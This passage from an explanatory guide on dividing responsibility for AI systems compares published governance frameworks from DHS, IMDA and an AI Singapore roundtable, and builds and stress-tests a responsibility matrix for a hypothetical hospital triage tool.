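For most everyday harm, negligence and product liability are probably enough if courts can make developers disclose their evidence, as the EU directive allows. The case for strict liability is stronger for catastrophes, because victims would struggle to prove fault and no deployer could have prevented the harm. But a developer worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of the damage, so it has too little reason to take care, just like the start-up with $1 million. The United States deals with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring plant operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a large accident. A similar pool for AI would compensate more victims and give each developer a reason to watch the others. It would still need a limit, and somebody would have to bear the losses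 above it.

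## Writing down the allocation and checking it for gaps

A responsibility matrix is a table with one row for each duty and a column for the actor that leads it. Project managers often use a RACI chart, a version that marks who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. A RACI chart is usually enough inside one company, where a manager can settle any confusion. Organisations with no common manager need two more columns, one for evidence that somebody did the work and one for who can stop it.

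Each duty has to be narrow enough for one actor to lead, such as "test the tool on the records of 2,000 adults before the first sale". A duty that two organisations would share needs to be split into two rows. The lead should be a post, such as the hospital's medical director, because if a duty is assigned to "the hospital", there may be no one there who is responsible for it.

Barrett and colleagues recommend documenting the options a developer considered for reducing a risk and the reasons for its choice. It also helps to add a one-line reason to each row of a matrix, so that the next person in the post knows why the duty is theirs. The matrix isn't binding by itself, so each duty also has to appear in a grant agreement, an investment agreement or a contract.

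### Three published models

In November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. Two law firms, Morrison Foerster (2025) and Baker McKenzie, describe how it divides the work. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, covers AI agents. AI Singapore, a national research programme, held a discussion on how to divide responsibility between developers and deployers. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* summarises the result in a table.

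| Model | Roles | How it arranges the duties | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS | Cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, the public sector | By five areas of work, from securing computers to monitoring results | No role, though the public sector should enable safety research |
| IMDA | Model developers, platform providers, tool providers, system providers, deployers, end users | Mostly by team within the deployer | No role |
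| Norhashim | Developers, deployers, users, academia, regulators | By four stages, from research to use | No role |

The DHS framework divides related duties well among different actors. According to Baker McKenzie's table, cloud companies watch for anomalous activity, developers watch for unusual or adversarial use of their models, and infrastructure operators track performance and run tests after incidents, so each actor monitors something it can see. However, the roles are broad. An AI developer is anyone who helps to "develop, train, and/or enable access to AI models or applications", so a university that trains a model and a start-up that sells a product based on it share one row of the table, and each could easily leave a fault for the other to handle.

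The framework soon lost its institutional support. DHS dismissed the members of its advisory committees in January 2025, as Reuters reported. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then abolished the AI Safety and Security Board, which had advised on the framework, effective 7 March. CISA, DHS's cybersecurity agency, still listed the framework on its *Partner AI Publications* page in October 2025. But CISA has been missing from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, 2026), so it is unclear who would update the framework. Its five roles are still a reasonable checklist for a power company or a hospital, if someone there keeps it current.

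IMDA's framework gives the most help with naming leads inside one organisation. It divides a deployer's work among senior decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. In one example, PwC Singapore describes how it divided the work on an agent system that drafts parts of internal reports:

- The owner of the use case confirms that the system suits its purpose and that people supervise it properly.
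- A technology risk team advises on controls.
- The team that built the system maintains it and watches for changes in the underlying model, so that users don't have to.
- Specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it.

PwC divides the work clearly but does not say who can suspend the system or who takes over if one of these teams fails. Dealing with outside suppliers largely falls to the deployer. IMDA advises deployers to clarify each side's obligations in the contract and, if gaps remain, to reconsider whether the risk is tolerable.

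The roundtable's table is easy to read, but it often gives several actors the same duty. For example, it assigns protocols for service disruptions to developers, deployers and regulators. It also assigns both developers and deployers to identify gaps in responsibility between them, without saying which should lead. Norhashim's text is more useful on this point because it describes deployers as the focal point for managing risk and dividing responsibility. The table also ends at the use stage and has no column for retirement.

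IMDA's omission of funders is understandable because its readers are organisations that deploy agents, but the same omission is harder to justify in the roundtable's table, which starts with research. Anyone who copies one of these models will need to add rows for funders.

### A matrix for a hospital triage tool

Suppose a public agency gives a university a three-year grant to train a model that estimates how urgently an emergency patient needs a doctor. A start-up with money from a venture fund licenses the model and builds a triage tool, which it runs on its own servers. A hospital uses the tool to suggest the order in which doctors see patients, and a nurse makes the final decision. A first draft of the matrix follows.

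| | Duty | Lead | Support | Evidence | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write the first risk statement | University's lead researcher | An emergency nurse as adviser | Dated statement | Agency, by refusing the grant |
| 2 | Set the grant's conditions | Agency's programme manager | Independent reviewer | Signed agreement listing tests and payments | Agency, until it signs |
| 3 | Test the model before licensing it | University's lead researcher | Outside tester, paid from the grant | Test report, with the ages of the patients in the data | University's head of research; the agency can hold back its last payment |
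| 4 | Pass on faults found in the model later | University's lead researcher | Start-up | Dated fault notices | University, if the licence lets it suspend use |
| 5 | Review the risks before investing | Partner at the venture fund | Clinical adviser | Memo listing risks and conditions | Fund, but only its own money |
| 6 | Test the tool on its intended patients | Start-up's safety officer | University, outside evaluator | Results by age group and version | Start-up's safety officer |
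| 7 | Approve the tool for the emergency department | Hospital's medical director | Nurses, start-up | Results of a silent trial | Medical director |
| 8 | Check the tool's suggestions on each shift | Nurse in charge | Managers who set staffing | How often nurses overrule the tool, and how quickly they respond | Nurse in charge, for that shift |
| 9 | Compare suggestions with outcomes and report harm | Hospital's safety manager | Start-up, which warns other hospitals | Quarterly results and incident log | Medical director |
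| 10 | Correct faults in the tool | Start-up's head of engineering | University; hospital retests | Notice of each change and new test results | Start-up can withdraw a version, and the hospital can stop using it |
| 11 | Retire the tool | Hospital's head of IT | Start-up | Switch-off record, saved logs, a rehearsal without the tool | Medical director, if the department is not ready |

The evidence for row 8 follows IMDA's framework, which suggests monitoring override rates and response times to detect people who trust a system too readily.

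The last column is deliberately specific about what each funder can stop, and neither funder leads a row about how well the tool performs.

### Five checks on every row

Each row has to pass five checks:

- **One named lead.** Exactly one post in one organisation leads the duty.
- **Information.** The lead can get the facts it needs in time to use them.
- **Power to act.** The lead can carry out the duty without somebody else quietly overruling it.
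- **Money and staff.** The lead has both for as long as the duty lasts.
- **Successor.** Somebody has agreed to take over if the lead leaves or fails.

Barrett and colleagues' rule gives a task to whoever has enough information, capability or opportunity to do it. That covers part of the check for gaps, but a lead who meets these criteria could still have no backup.

| Row | One named lead | Information | Power to act | Money and staff | Successor |
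|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Co-applicant |
| 2. Grant conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deputy manager |
| 3. Test the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the grant | Co-applicant |
| 4. Pass on later faults | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Only until the grant ends** | **None** |
| 5. Review before investing | Yes | **No test report from the university** | Yes | Yes | Another partner |
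| 6. Test the tool | Yes | Yes | **Chief executive can overrule** | Yes | Outside consultant |
| 7. Approve the tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deputy director |
| 8. Check suggestions | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No extra time** | Next nurse in charge |
| 9. Compare with outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deputy manager |
| 10. Correct faults | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **None outside the start-up** |
| 11. Retire the tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deputy head of IT |

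Five of the eleven rows fail, and three of them are fairly easy to fix. The venture fund can ask for the university's test report before it signs. It can also use the investment agreement to protect the start-up's safety officer, for instance by requiring a recorded board vote before the chief executive launches a version that the officer has rejected. The vote doesn't guarantee a cautious decision, but the directors will know that they are deciding whether to launch.

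The nurses need time to do the checks in their row. If 120 patients arrive each day and a proper check takes two minutes, the department needs four more hours of nursing a day. A hospital that cannot pay for those hours should use the tool on fewer patients.

Reading down the column of leads also shows how much depends on one person. The university's lead researcher holds three duties, so one resignation would affect all of them. That researcher also tests the model the team built, so the matrix gives the head of research the power to stop the licence.

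### The start-up goes bankrupt

Suppose the start-up fails eighteen months after launch, but its servers keep running for a few weeks. Nurses carry on using the tool because it still works. If it starts to underrate the urgency of patients with chest pain, nobody can correct it (row 10), and nobody warns the other hospitals (row 9).

The start-up could deposit its code, the model and the test results with an independent agent, who would release them to customers if the company failed. The hospital also needs the university's permission to keep using the model, because the start-up's licence may end when the company closes. Someone then has to maintain the tool. If upkeep costs $240,000 a year, eight hospitals could pay $30,000 each, but a hospital on its own would probably have to give up the tool.

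A lone hospital should therefore write "none" in the successor column and add a trigger to the retirement row. For example, the head of IT switches the tool off on the day the start-up can no longer correct it, and the department returns to the triage procedure it has rehearsed.

The venture fund is not a suitable successor, since it has no engineers. It could instead require the start-up to set aside $60,000, enough for three months of upkeep, so that hospitals have time to switch. Someone outside the company should hold that money, because otherwise creditors may claim it.

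### The grant ends before the product launches

Suppose the grant ends in month 36 and the hospital starts using the tool in month 50. In month 45, a student at the university discovers that the model treats a missing blood pressure reading as normal. The lead researcher has moved to another job, and nobody at the university is responsible for telling the start-up. Row 4 fails because it provides no money for this task after the grant ends and no one to take it over.

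It would be better to move the duty to the university's licensing office, which will outlast the project, than to extend the grant until launch. The agency cannot know when a product will launch, or whether one ever will. The start-up can pay for a researcher to help the office for two days a month. At $600 a day, that costs $14,400 a year.

Before month 36, the agency can make the last payment conditional on the university promising to put these terms into any licence for the model. It can do this even if no company has shown interest yet.

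Whoever repairs a gap should then check whether the repair would still work if the other failures happened. In this case, the researcher's pay would stop if the start-up went bankrupt. The licensing office should therefore keep a list of the hospitals that use the tool, so that it can at least warn them directly.

### The hospital uses the tool on children

The start-up tested the tool on adults, and the medical director approved it for adults. Six months later, a nearby children's clinic closes, and families start bringing their children to the emergency department. The nurses enter the children's details into the same tool. A heart rate of 130 is a warning sign in an adult at rest but can be normal in a baby, so the tool may rank healthy babies ahead of adults who need a doctor sooner. It may also miss signs of illness that look different in children.

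The approval in row 7 fails even though it passed all five checks. The medical director had the evidence, the power and a deputy, but the duty ended with the original approval, and no row covered a change of patients. The checks can only test rows that exist. One way to find missing rows is to imagine specific failures.

The repair is a new row:

| Duty | Lead | Support | Evidence | Who can stop the work | Successor |
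|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each new group of patients before using the tool on them | Hospital's medical director | A children's doctor; the start-up, which tests the tool on children's records | Separate results for babies, young children and teenagers | Medical director; the software gives no suggestion for patients under 18 until the approval | Deputy director |

The results have to be separate because one figure for everyone under 18 could hide poor performance on babies. The start-up should also make the software withhold its suggestion when a patient's age is missing.

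An age limit in the manual would be much weaker than this block, because a nurse may never have read the manual. IMDA likewise prefers access controls to prompts for limiting what agents do. If the start-up declines to test the tool on children, the hospital keeps the block and nurses triage children without the tool.

### Signs of a bad allocation

Some faults are visible in the wording, before anyone applies the checks.

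| Wording in a draft | What is wrong | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "All parties will monitor the tool" | Each party can assume that another is doing it | The hospital's safety manager compares suggestions with outcomes every quarter |
| "The agency certifies that the model is safe" | The agency cannot test the model, and a hospital may rely on the certificate | The agency holds back its last payment until it receives the outside tester's report |
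| "The fund ensures responsible development" | The fund does not direct the engineers, and nobody could show whether it had done this | The fund's director asks for the test results before each launch and records the vote |
| "The developer will fix problems promptly" | It could mean the university or the start-up, and there is no deadline | The start-up's head of engineering corrects or withdraws a faulty version within five days |
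| "The nurse is responsible for all final decisions" | It blames the nurse for faults that a nurse cannot see | The nurse checks each suggestion, and the start-up answers for the tool's accuracy |
| "Staff will follow the safety policy" | A policy does not show what anyone did | The nurse in charge records each suggestion that staff overrule |

Other signs are visible only in the table as a whole. If the same person leads a duty, produces the only evidence for it and is the only one who can stop the work, nobody is checking that person. If the smallest organisation leads most of the rows, that may be because it had the least bargaining power. A funder may have good reason to appear only in the first few rows, as the agency does here, but an investor that still has a board seat should usually have duties after launch.

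The matrix needs a date and someone to keep it current, or it will soon be wrong. The start-up is the natural choice here because it deals with the university, the fund and the hospital. It should review the matrix whenever the model changes, a lead leaves, new funding arrives or the hospital wants to use the tool on different patients. The hospital should keep its own copy, since it will need the matrix most if the start-up disappears.
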